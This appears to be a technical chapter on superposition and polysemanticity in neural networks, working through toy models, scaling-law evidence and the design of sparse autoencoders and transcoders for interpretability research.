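L ∼ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)².

The first sum is the feature benefit, which falls to zero as each feature's vector reaches length 1. The second is the penalty for interference. For two equally important features in one dimension, with weights a and b, the loss simplifies to 2 − 2(a² + b²) + (a² + b²)². This depends only on a² + b² and has its minimum of 1 when a² + b² = 1. Keeping one feature and dropping the other achieves this minimum. Storing both at full length, as 1 and −1, gives a loss of 2. If one feature is more important, the best solution gives it the whole dimension.

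The ReLU changes the penalty. Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active, and at high sparsity the inputs with one active feature dominate. With 20 features that are each active 1% of the time, for example, 91% of the inputs with anything active have exactly one active feature. If that feature has strength 1, its share of the loss is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)².

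The two sums are again feature benefit and interference, but the ReLU now sets negative interference to zero, so it adds no error. Opposite directions have a dot product of −1, so two features stored in opposite directions cause no error as long as they are never active together. A slightly negative bias can also push small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it. Inputs with several active features still cause errors, but sparsity makes such inputs rare.

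### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, analysed by Shi and colleagues, two independent features are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If a network stores them in one dimension as 1 and −1 and reads them with ReLUs, it makes an error only when both are active. The activation is then zero, so the network misses both features, and the expected squared error is 2p². If it stores one feature and always outputs zero for the other, the error is p. The better arrangement therefore changes abruptly at p = 1/2, below which storing both features gives the smaller error.

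We can extend this by giving the second feature an importance of r, while the first has an importance of 1:

| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Keep only the first feature | rp |
| Keep only the second feature | p |
| Store them as an opposite pair | (1 + r)p² |

The pair is best when p is below both r/(1 + r) and 1/(1 + r). For equally important features the limit is one half. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, the limit falls to about 9%, and above it the network should drop the less important feature. (A network can do slightly better by outputting a dropped feature's average instead of zero. With equal importance, this lowers the limit from one half to one third.)

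Elhage and colleagues mapped these regions by varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the fraction of inputs on which each feature was active from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks for each combination. In one region the network did not store the second feature, in another that feature took up the whole dimension, and in a third the two features formed an opposite pair. The researchers call the sharp boundaries between regions phase changes. At a boundary the loss curves of two arrangements cross, so a small change in sparsity makes a quite different set of weights the best one.

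Three outside groups reproduced some of the main results. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, found that the map looks quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature loss exactly, ignoring the biases, and found another solution when features are dense and both important. In that solution, both weights have the same sign and a magnitude of about 0.7, so the network cannot distinguish the features.

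The two-feature case also shows that a weak result from a linear probe doesn't prove that a feature is missing. A linear probe predicts a feature from a weighted sum of the coordinates, and researchers often train one to test whether an activation vector contains the feature. Shi and colleagues calculate that for the opposite pair, the best linear probe explains only half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are. A ReLU readout explains 99% of the variance when p is 1%.

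### Triangles, pentagons and fractions of a dimension

With more features and dimensions, the arrangements become more varied. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the networks stored almost exactly two features per dimension, because the features formed opposite pairs. To see how much room a single feature had, they defined its dimensionality:

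D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The sum includes feature i itself. A feature orthogonal to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a feature in an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For three directions at 120 degrees, each feature has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

The features in the trained networks clustered at a few fractions, each of which matches a regular arrangement:

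| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network with 30 dimensions can contain many such groups, each in its own few dimensions and at right angles to the others, so features in different groups don't interfere. Several of the shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons on a sphere would spread out to minimise their energy. The shapes match because the interference penalty acts much like a repulsive force between the feature directions.

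*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies the same quantity, which it calls capacity. The capacities of all the features cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so when the total is at this limit, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it.

These shapes depend on the features being identical and independent. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features in a pentagon rarer than the rest, the other four moved closer to it. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer, the other four formed two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

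Correlations between features also affected their directions. Features that always occurred together usually received orthogonal directions, because they would otherwise interfere on every input where they appeared. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten such features, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, although the two sets overlapped. Without enough room for orthogonal directions, correlated features ended up side by side, so their interference strengthened the reading of features that were present. With still less room, the network merged them into their sum, as PCA would. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

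If real networks behave the same way, PCA could work on a narrow set of inputs even though it fails on the whole range. Unrelated features would also not share directions at random. Two separately trained networks might combine the same unrelated features, so finding a combination in both would not show that the combination is a single concept.

Interference also makes a network easier to attack, because small changes to many unimportant features can add up to a large error in an important one. The toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks as superposition increased. Elhage and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that superposition explains the attacks that fool real image classifiers, and those attacks have other good explanations. They also think that the regular shapes may occur only in the toy model.

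### When features line up with neurons

The hidden layer h in these networks has no nonlinearity and so no privileged basis, which means that it cannot tell us whether features line up with neurons. To study that, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

They used ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons, and trained 1,000 networks for each sparsity level to find the one with the lowest loss. When each feature was active on at least half of the inputs, every neuron represented one feature. When each was active on 20% to 50% of inputs, the three most important features kept their own neurons and three more shared the other two. Below about 8% all the neurons were polysemantic, and below about 4% each feature was represented by a pair of neurons. (Five neurons form exactly ten pairs.)

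A weakness of this task is that it doesn't require the hidden ReLU, and the network learns to bypass it where possible. If the hidden layer has a bias, for instance, the network learns to shift all the neurons into the positive range, where a ReLU does nothing. The researchers therefore turned to a task that needs the nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of every feature. The strengths now ranged from −1 to 1, and the network could use different matrices for reading and writing. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution takes two neurons per feature, so the 40 neurons in this experiment could handle 20 of the 100 features exactly.

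Each neuron represented one feature even when each feature was active on only 30% of inputs. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. Between these two levels, the networks had single-feature neurons for the important features and mixed neurons for the less important ones. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would think it had a single meaning.

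Some neurons handled two features with unequal weights. For example, a neuron might read two features with weights 2 and −1/2 and write them with weights 1/2 and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so it correctly writes 1 to the first output but also writes an erroneous 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the activation is 1/2, so the neuron correctly writes 1 to the second output and an erroneous 1/4 to the first. Another neuron lowers the second output below zero whenever the first feature would cause the large error, and the final ReLU sets the negative value to zero.

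This experiment shows that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. But the network handles each feature separately and in only one step. Most of what a language model does involves combinations of features over many layers.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable in a layer with a privileged basis, but they can also occur without superposition. Orthogonal features that aren't aligned with the neuron axes produce them, as the French and question features did in the tiny network earlier, and a rotation is enough to separate those features.

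The loss function can also favour polysemantic neurons during training. Elhage and colleagues had suggested training networks without superposition, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts to do so. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, which eliminated superposition, individual neurons still had several meanings.

They explain this with a network whose single neuron is either on or off. Each input has one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. The loss is the cross-entropy used to train language models, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct token.

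If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on, and the loss is zero. For the other three features, it can only give each possible token a probability of 1/3, at a loss of ln 3. The average loss over the four features is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, two tokens are possible whether it is on or off, and the network gives each a probability of 1/2. The average loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that is on for two features.

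This neuron's activation is the same whether the input had A or B, so later layers can't use it to distinguish them. The network stores only the fact that one of them is present here, so a better choice of directions couldn't separate the two.

The result depends on the loss. With the squared error of the predicted probabilities instead of cross-entropy, both options give a loss of exactly 1/2. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error can favour the neuron with one meaning if the features differ in importance. The toy models of superposition used squared error, so they don't show this source of polysemantic neurons.

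Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a neuron can also end up with several features by chance, even when there are enough neurons for all of them. The weights start out random, so one neuron may happen to respond more strongly than any other neuron to two unrelated features. If training rewards sparse activations, for example through a penalty on their size, each feature tends to concentrate on the neuron where it started out strongest, and both features end up on the same neuron.

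In a layer with d neurons, two given features have a 1/d chance of starting out strongest on the same neuron. With n features, there should be about n²/(2d) such collisions. In about half of them, the two weights have opposite signs, so a ReLU at the output can keep the features apart. These collisions add no error, and training doesn't undo them. This predicts roughly n²/(4d) polysemantic neurons, or 64 for 256 features in 256 neurons and 4 for the same features in 4,096 neurons. Training runs roughly matched the formula. However, the training data never had two features active at once. If features did occur together, sharing a neuron would cause errors that training could reduce by separating them.

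So a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition, but Elhage and colleagues relied on such neurons to connect their toy models to real networks. They noted that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer, and that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. Superposition would explain both observations, but the observations don't rule out other causes of polysemanticity.

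### Superposition and scaling laws

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of the number of parameters, a pattern called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tried to explain it with a version of the toy model in which some features are more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks the weights. Negative weight decay pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, so the network represented all the features.

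With little superposition, the loss came from the features the network ignored. It followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did too. If the i-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss fell roughly as 1/d^(α−1).

With strong superposition, every feature had a direction and most of the loss came from interference. The squared overlap between two directions in d dimensions is about 1/d, so the loss should also fall as 1/d. It did for a wide range of feature frequency distributions, and fell faster only when the frequencies were very uneven.

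Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated every token as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/d. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of 1/d, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models, which come from an influential study of scaling.

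The exponents are close to the predicted 1, but several other things could produce them. Larger models in these families have more layers as well as more dimensions, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the part of the loss that depends on depth falls at a similar rate. They also mention an earlier model in which the loss falls as 1/d because many components do the same job and their errors average out, although they think this model applies to networks with more capacity than necessary. The output matrix has to store tokens in superposition because the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions, but the study doesn't measure whether the more abstract features inside a model also outnumber its dimensions.

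### Interference in a trained transformer

More direct evidence comes from a language model small enough to examine weight by weight. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Part of the score for each possible next token comes straight from the current token, bypassing attention and the MLP. This part is the dot product of the current token's starting vector and the next token's output direction. Turner and colleagues call such a product a virtual weight because it describes the connection between two parts of the model, but training never sets it directly.

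Two matrices containing only 2.1 million numbers produce the 16.8 million virtual weights between pairs of tokens. Training cannot adjust each virtual weight without changing others, so some connections may exist only as side effects. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight "interference" if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

They found a clear example in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" supports "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has on the prediction makes it worse. The weight does little harm in practice because other parts of the model outweigh it.

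Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the weight changes the model's predictions. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, and is negative for a harmful weight. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, and about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The size of a virtual weight was generally a poor predictor of its usefulness. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

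To cover the whole model, they also had to choose units for the MLP layer. They used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input through sparse latents. This turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. (These losses use natural logarithms, like the ln 2 above, and the model's training loss was about 3.3.)

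That still left too many weights to interpret. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many of these were too close to zero to be sure. Turner and colleagues estimate that tens of millions of weights would remain to be interpreted, and they suspect that the model would look simpler in a better basis. But a much simpler description may not exist.

The "IN" example does not depend on the transcoder. Tokens are features we know in advance, and there are 16 times as many of them as dimensions in this model's residual stream. So the study demonstrates superposition and its drawbacks in a trained transformer, but it does not show that the MLP layer represents more features than it has neurons. Some researchers now argue that MLP neurons are not in superposition at all.

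### What built-in features leave open

In the toy models, the researchers chose the features, their number and how often each was active, as well as a loss that rewards the network for reconstructing each feature separately. The experiments show that training under these conditions produces superposition when that lowers the loss. They cannot show that a language model has such a set of features, because nobody specifies one for it and its training rewards only predicting the next token.

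Even if the list exists, we can't tell from the toy results how much superposition to expect in real models. The same small network can store none or all of its features in superposition, depending on how sparse and important they are. Elhage and colleagues would like to measure sparsity and importance in real models, but a researcher can count how often a feature is active only after finding it.

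## How a sparse autoencoder searches for feature directions

In the toy models, researchers could read each feature's direction from the weights, because they had chosen the features themselves. With a language model they have only recorded activation vectors, and they have to infer both the feature directions and how strongly each one is active in each vector. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, write the problem as a matrix factorisation:

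X = HV.

Each row of X is one activation vector, and each row of V is the direction of one feature. Each row of H lists the strengths of all the features in one activation vector, and most of its entries are zero. We know X and want to find H and V. Without further assumptions, there are infinitely many solutions. For instance, the coordinate axes and their negatives can serve as V whatever the features are. We hope that only the true directions allow H to be very sparse.

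This problem, known as sparse coding or sparse dictionary learning, is older than language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who in the 1990s learned a dictionary for small patches of natural photographs. Most of the dictionary's directions were short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

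Compressed sensing deals with half of the problem, finding the sparse code when the dictionary is already known. Even this half is NP-hard in its exact form, as Bricken and colleagues point out, so no known method solves every case quickly. Practical methods solve an easier version of the problem or add directions one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) simplifies the search further by computing the whole code with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity. It learns that matrix together with the dictionary.

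### Encoder, decoder and loss

The version that Bricken and colleagues used has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a code f, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the vector:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The code has one entry for each latent. Row i of the matrix W_e is the reading vector of latent i, entry i of b_e is its bias, and column i of W_d is its dictionary direction, d_i. The SAE subtracts the offset b_d before encoding and adds it back at the end, so the latents need only represent how x differs from a typical activation. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer with 512 neurons, mostly using 4,096 latents, which gives each matrix about 2.1 million entries.

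Training minimises the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, λ‖f‖₁, where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations (none of which is negative) and the constant λ sets how heavily the sum is weighted. We want the number of active latents, written ‖f‖₀ or L0, to be small. But that number stays the same when an activation changes slightly, so it provides no gradient to train on, and we use the L1 penalty instead.

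An SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents by halving every activation and doubling the length of every dictionary direction. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues keep every dictionary direction at length 1. A later alternative multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

Cunningham and colleagues used the same vector to read and write each latent. They expected the reading and writing directions to be similar, and sharing one vector halves the memory needed. Sharing did not hurt performance on the residual stream but somewhat reduced it on MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues used separate vectors and found that latents with similar dictionary directions had reading vectors tilted away from each other. This reduces interference, as in the earlier example where reading along (1, −0.75) instead of (1,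 0) removed the false signal from a feature along (0.6, 0.8). When Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, the median cosine similarity between a latent's two vectors was only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees.

### One training step

To prepare the data, Bricken and colleagues ran their transformer on 40 million passages, recorded the MLP activations for 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them. Each training step then takes 8,192 vectors that the SAE has not seen before:

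1. The encoder computes a code for each vector, and the decoder computes a reconstruction from it.
2. The training program computes the loss and its gradient with respect to every weight and bias.
3. It removes the part of each dictionary direction's gradient that would only change the direction's length.
4. The Adam optimizer updates the weights, and the program rescales the dictionary directions to length 1.

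They repeated this a million times, using about 8 billion activation vectors.

Let r = x − x̂ be the part of the vector that the SAE did not reconstruct. For an active latent, the derivative of the loss with respect to its activation f_i is λ − 2d_i · r, so a gradient step raises the activation if d_i · r is greater than λ/2 and lowers it if d_i · r is smaller. The derivative with respect to the dictionary direction d_i is −2f_i r, so the step also moves d_i towards the missing part r, by an amount proportional to f_i.

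Suppose a single latent reads and writes along (0.8, 0.6), with no biases and λ = 0.1. On the input (1, 0), its activation is 0.8, the reconstruction is (0.64, 0.48), and r is (0.36, −0.48). A plain gradient step of size 0.1 moves the dictionary direction to about (0.86, 0.52), which reduces its angle to the input from 37 to 31 degrees. After many such steps on similar inputs, the latent points in their direction. An inactive latent receives no gradient from the input.

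The argument that cross-entropy favours neurons with several meanings does not apply to the SAE's latents, because the SAE minimises squared error. But its loss does not measure meaning or how the language model uses its activations, so if the latents turn out to be interpretable or to affect the output predictably, this is independent evidence that they correspond to something in the model.

### Why the penalty selects feature directions

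The three directions at 120 degrees from earlier show how the penalty works. Suppose one of the three features is active on each input, always with strength 1, so that every activation vector is d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) or d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). One possible dictionary consists of these three directions. Another consists of the two coordinate axes and their negatives. An SAE can rebuild all the data perfectly with either, so the reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them. The L1 costs do:

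| Activation vector | Three feature directions | Axes and their negatives |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 1 | 1 |
| d₂ | 1 | 0.5 + 0.866 = 1.366 |
| d₃ | 1 | 0.5 + 0.866 = 1.366 |
| **Mean** | 1 | 1.244 |

The axes need a larger total activation because they rebuild d₂ and d₃ by combining steps in different directions. The shortest route to a point is a straight line, so with dictionary directions of length 1, the activations needed to rebuild a vector add up to at least the vector's length. They add up to exactly that length only if every active direction points the same way as the vector. The total activation per input therefore can't be less than 1 here, and only a dictionary that contains all three feature directions can reach this minimum.

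By the same argument, the penalty can be lower when a latent represents a combination of features. If the first two features are active together, the activation vector is d₁ + d₂, which also has length 1. The penalty is 2 if the SAE describes this vector with the two feature directions, but only 1 if it uses a single latent that points along the sum. Even if two features have perpendicular directions, their sum has length 1.41, so one latent for the combination still gives a smaller penalty than two separate ones. If the features often occur together, a latent for the pair therefore lowers the loss. If they rarely do, it reduces the average penalty very little, and an SAE with a limited number of latents will reach a lower loss by using that latent for something else.

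### What one layer of encoding cannot do

Even when an SAE has the right dictionary, its encoder may not find the right code. Suppose that zero, one or two of the three features can now be active at once, each with strength 1. The latent for the first feature should have activation 1 whenever that feature is active and 0 otherwise.

No latent of the form ReLU(w · x + b) does this. The first feature is active in three of the possible vectors: d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃. Since the output must be 1 for each of them, the ReLU has no effect there, and

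w · d₁ + b = 1

w · d₁ + w · d₂ + b = 1

w · d₁ + w · d₃ + b = 1.

Subtracting the first equation from the others gives w · d₂ = 0 and w · d₃ = 0. The three directions sum to zero, so w · d₁ is also zero, which leaves b = 1. The latent then has activation 1 on every input, including the zero vector, where no feature is active.

The vector contains the strengths of both features, since a search for the sparsest non-negative code recovers them. A single latent that reads along d₁ can also detect the first feature, but its activation falls from 1 to 1/2 when a second feature is present.

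With six latents, an SAE can reconstruct all of these vectors exactly, but it doesn't recover the three features. The vectors with one or two active features are the corners of a regular hexagon, which are the three feature directions and their negatives. If u is one corner, ReLU(2u · x − 1) is 1 at u and 0 at the other five corners and at the origin, so the SAE can give every corner its own latent. The L1 penalty of this code is never more than 1, whereas the true code has a penalty of 2 for a pair. However, three of the latents represent pairs of features, and the other three each represent a single feature but turn off whenever a second feature is active.

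A fixed linear readout can need many more dimensions than a search. Shi and colleagues review results showing that a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to k² to read every combination of k active features. A search for a sparse code can succeed with a number roughly proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. The k² result doesn't apply directly to an SAE's encoder, which also has biases and a ReLU to remove small errors.

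Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger methods. They chose SAEs partly because SAEs could train on billions of vectors, and partly because a stronger method might be "too strong" and recover features that the language model itself cannot read. The model surely doesn't solve an NP-hard problem at every layer to read its features. Its MLP layers, much like an SAE's encoder, apply a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, so the two should be about equally able to read features in superposition.

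I think this argument supports a limit on the encoder's strength, but not necessarily this limit. In the hexagon, three of the six latents together give the first feature's exact strength: the one for d₁ alone and the two for pairs that include it. An MLP layer could compute the same three values with three neurons and write their sum to the residual stream, so it could recover that strength even though no single latent can. According to Shi and colleagues, later work that repeated the argument for weak encoders did not test it and left that for the future.

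### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty depends on how strongly a latent is active, as well as whether it is active. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction and its feature has strength 1. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the activation is 1/2, half the feature's actual strength. Lowering the activation this way doesn't make the code sparser, because one latent is active either way.

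Multiplying the activations by a constant after training corrects this bias only in part. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the penalty also leads to worse directions. They therefore split the encoder in two. One part, the gate, decides whether each latent is active, and the other estimates how strongly:

f = 1[W_gate(x − b_d) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_d) + b_mag).

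The first factor is 1 for latents whose gate is open and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. To save parameters, both parts use the same directions and differ only in scale and bias. The penalty applies only to the gate's values before the step function turns them into 0 or 1, so it no longer pushes the estimated strengths down.

The gate's step function has no useful gradient, so the reconstruction error can't train the gate, and the penalty alone would close it for every latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore add a third term to the loss, which measures how well the decoder can rebuild x from the gate's positive values. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. Each training update of a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation, so the researchers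 gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents in the comparison.

The gated encoder is equivalent to a single encoder with a different nonlinearity, the JumpReLU, which sets values up to a threshold θ to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. For example, suppose that before the nonlinearity a latent has the value 1 when its feature is active, and up to 0.3 from interference when it isn't. A ReLU lets the interference through. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes the interference but also reduces the correct value to 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 removes the interference and leaves the correct value at 1. The JumpReLU can't solve the hexagon problem, because its output above the threshold is still linear.

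Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train these thresholds directly, one for each latent, and penalise the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations. A small change in a threshold usually doesn't affect the loss on a single input, so the gradient is zero. But it does affect the average loss over many inputs, because on a few of them the latent's value is close enough to the threshold to cross it. The method estimates the gradient from inputs where this value is in a narrow window around the threshold. If turning the latent off on these inputs would increase the reconstruction error by less than λ on average, the threshold rises, and otherwise it falls.

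JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, more accurately than Gated SAEs did at every level of sparsity. But a few of the JumpReLU SAEs' latents, fewer than 0.06%, were active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret.

### Setting the number of active latents

Researchers usually want a particular number of active latents, such as 50 per token, but λ only controls this number indirectly, so they have to train several SAEs with different values of λ to find one that works. A TopK SAE sets the number directly by keeping the k largest values in the code and setting the rest to zero. Training then needs no sparsity penalty, which avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

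TopK keeps k latents for every token, although a full stop may need fewer than a technical term. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token, by keeping the kB largest values across a batch of B tokens. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, with values 5, 4, 3 and 1 for the first and 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 for the first and only 2 for the second.

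During training, a token's code therefore depends on the other tokens in its batch. This would be awkward when analysing a single text, so after training, researchers switch to a fixed threshold estimated from the values that BatchTopK kept, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. The result works like a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold.

JumpReLU SAEs can also be trained to aim for a chosen number of active latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty on the number of active latents with a penalty on the squared difference between that number and a target. It also penalizes latents that are active too often, which can eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

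Chen and colleagues object that TopK still requires researchers to choose k, and that the latents it finds depend heavily on the random seed. Their method adjusts each latent's bias during training until the latent is active about as often as intended. They also prove that a simplified version recovers the true features if the data meet certain conditions.

### Dead latents

A latent that is inactive on all inputs is called dead. It takes up space in the dictionary without contributing anything, and the basic training method can't reactivate it because inactive latents get no gradient from the reconstruction error. In very wide SAEs, up to 90% of the latents can be dead unless researchers take countermeasures.

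Bricken and colleagues restarted dead latents after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps. For each latent that had been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps, they picked an input at random, favouring inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. They pointed the latent's dictionary direction and reading vector at this input. To limit disruption, they made the reading vector a fifth as long as the average for living latents, so the latent would respond weakly at first. The loss still jumped after each restart.

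Researchers at OpenAI, whose method Shi and colleagues describe, instead add a term to the loss that trains the dead latents to rebuild what the active latents missed. This gives the dead latents a gradient even though they play no part in the main reconstruction. The researchers also initialize each latent's reading vector to point along its dictionary direction. With both measures, only 7% of the latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4 activations.

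A latent that is rarely active may be no more useful than a dead one. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that were active on only about one token in 10 million, and almost none of them were interpretable. They think these latents are by-products of SAE training rather than features of the transformer. Counting only dead latents therefore underestimates how many latents in a dictionary are not useful.

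### The width of the dictionary

Researchers have to choose the number of latents without knowing how many features the language model has. They can't get that number from a trained SAE either. An SAE with 30 million latents is not evidence that the model has 30 million features, since many latents may overlap or split one feature between them.

More latents usually improve the reconstruction, but they can make the dictionary a worse description of the features. An SAE with enough latents can reduce the number active at once by giving a combination such as "French and about food" its own latent. The general latent for French may then stay off in French texts about food, an error known as absorption.

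Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, address this by training several dictionary sizes at once. They put the latents in a fixed order and require the first m₁ latents to reconstruct the activation vector alone, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. *VFUSE* (2026) writes the loss as

L = Σ_i w_i ‖x − x̂⁽ⁱ⁾‖²,

where x̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reconstruction from the first m_i latents and w_i is a weight. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), for example, the nested dictionaries contain an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the latents.

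The smallest dictionary has too few latents to give every combination its own, and it can't use the specialised latents further down the list, so it does best with general latents that stay on wherever they apply. Later latents can then add detail. The researchers chose this ordering, and the method works well only to the extent that the model's features range from general to specific.

### Reconstruction and what the model uses

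All of these variants still train the SAE to minimise squared error, which gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot, even if those directions have little effect on the model's output.

Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues that shows how much this can distort a dictionary. An ordinary SAE had 593 latents near one high-variance direction. Braun and colleagues then trained an SAE end to end by inserting its reconstruction into the language model and penalising changes in the model's predictions and later activations. This SAE had two latents near the same direction. Replacing the component along that direction with its value from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token, so most of the 593 latents were of little use for explaining the model's behaviour.

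End-to-end training has its own weaknesses. When the loss depended only on the model's predictions, different random seeds gave different latents, and the reconstructed activations could lead to the right output through different computations in the later layers than the original activations did. As a compromise, McDougall and colleagues train SAEs on squared error and then briefly fine-tune a few of them on a mixture of squared error and the change in the model's predictions.

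### What to decompose

An SAE can decompose any activation vector. Bricken and colleagues chose the activations of MLP neurons, which let them compare the latents directly with the neurons the latents were meant to improve on. Cunningham and colleagues mainly used the residual stream, whose coordinates are poor units of analysis. Other SAEs decompose the output that one attention or MLP layer adds to the residual stream.

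Each of these dictionaries describes the activations at one place in the model, but not how the model computes them. Suppose we have one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and want to know how a latent in the first affects a latent in the second. The effect passes through all the neurons of the layer, so it depends on which other latents are active.

A transcoder replaces the layer instead. It reads the MLP layer's input x and learns to predict the layer's output y:

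f = σ(W_e x + b_e), ŷ = W_d f + b_d, L = ‖y − ŷ‖².

Here σ is a nonlinearity such as the JumpReLU, and training adds a sparsity penalty as before. The reading vectors are in the layer's input space and the dictionary directions are in its output space, so the two no longer describe the same thing.

When transcoders replace two MLP layers, the direct effect of a latent in the first on a latent in the second is easy to calculate. It is the first latent's activation times the dot product of its dictionary direction with the second latent's reading vector. If the activation is 3 and the dot product is 0.4, the first latent adds 1.2 to the second latent's value before its nonlinearity. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. This calculation leaves out paths through attention and treats the normalization before the second layer as fixed.

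The drawback is that the explanation describes the transcoder, which might predict the layer's output well without computing it in the same way. It is also unclear how well transcoders predict. According to Shi and colleagues, one group found that they matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two other models, while another found that they did worse than SAEs on six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Part of what a layer does may also be nearly linear but take many latents to imitate. Skip transcoders therefore add a term W_skip x to the prediction to handle the linear part, and McDougall and colleagues found that this improves the predictions at a given sparsity.

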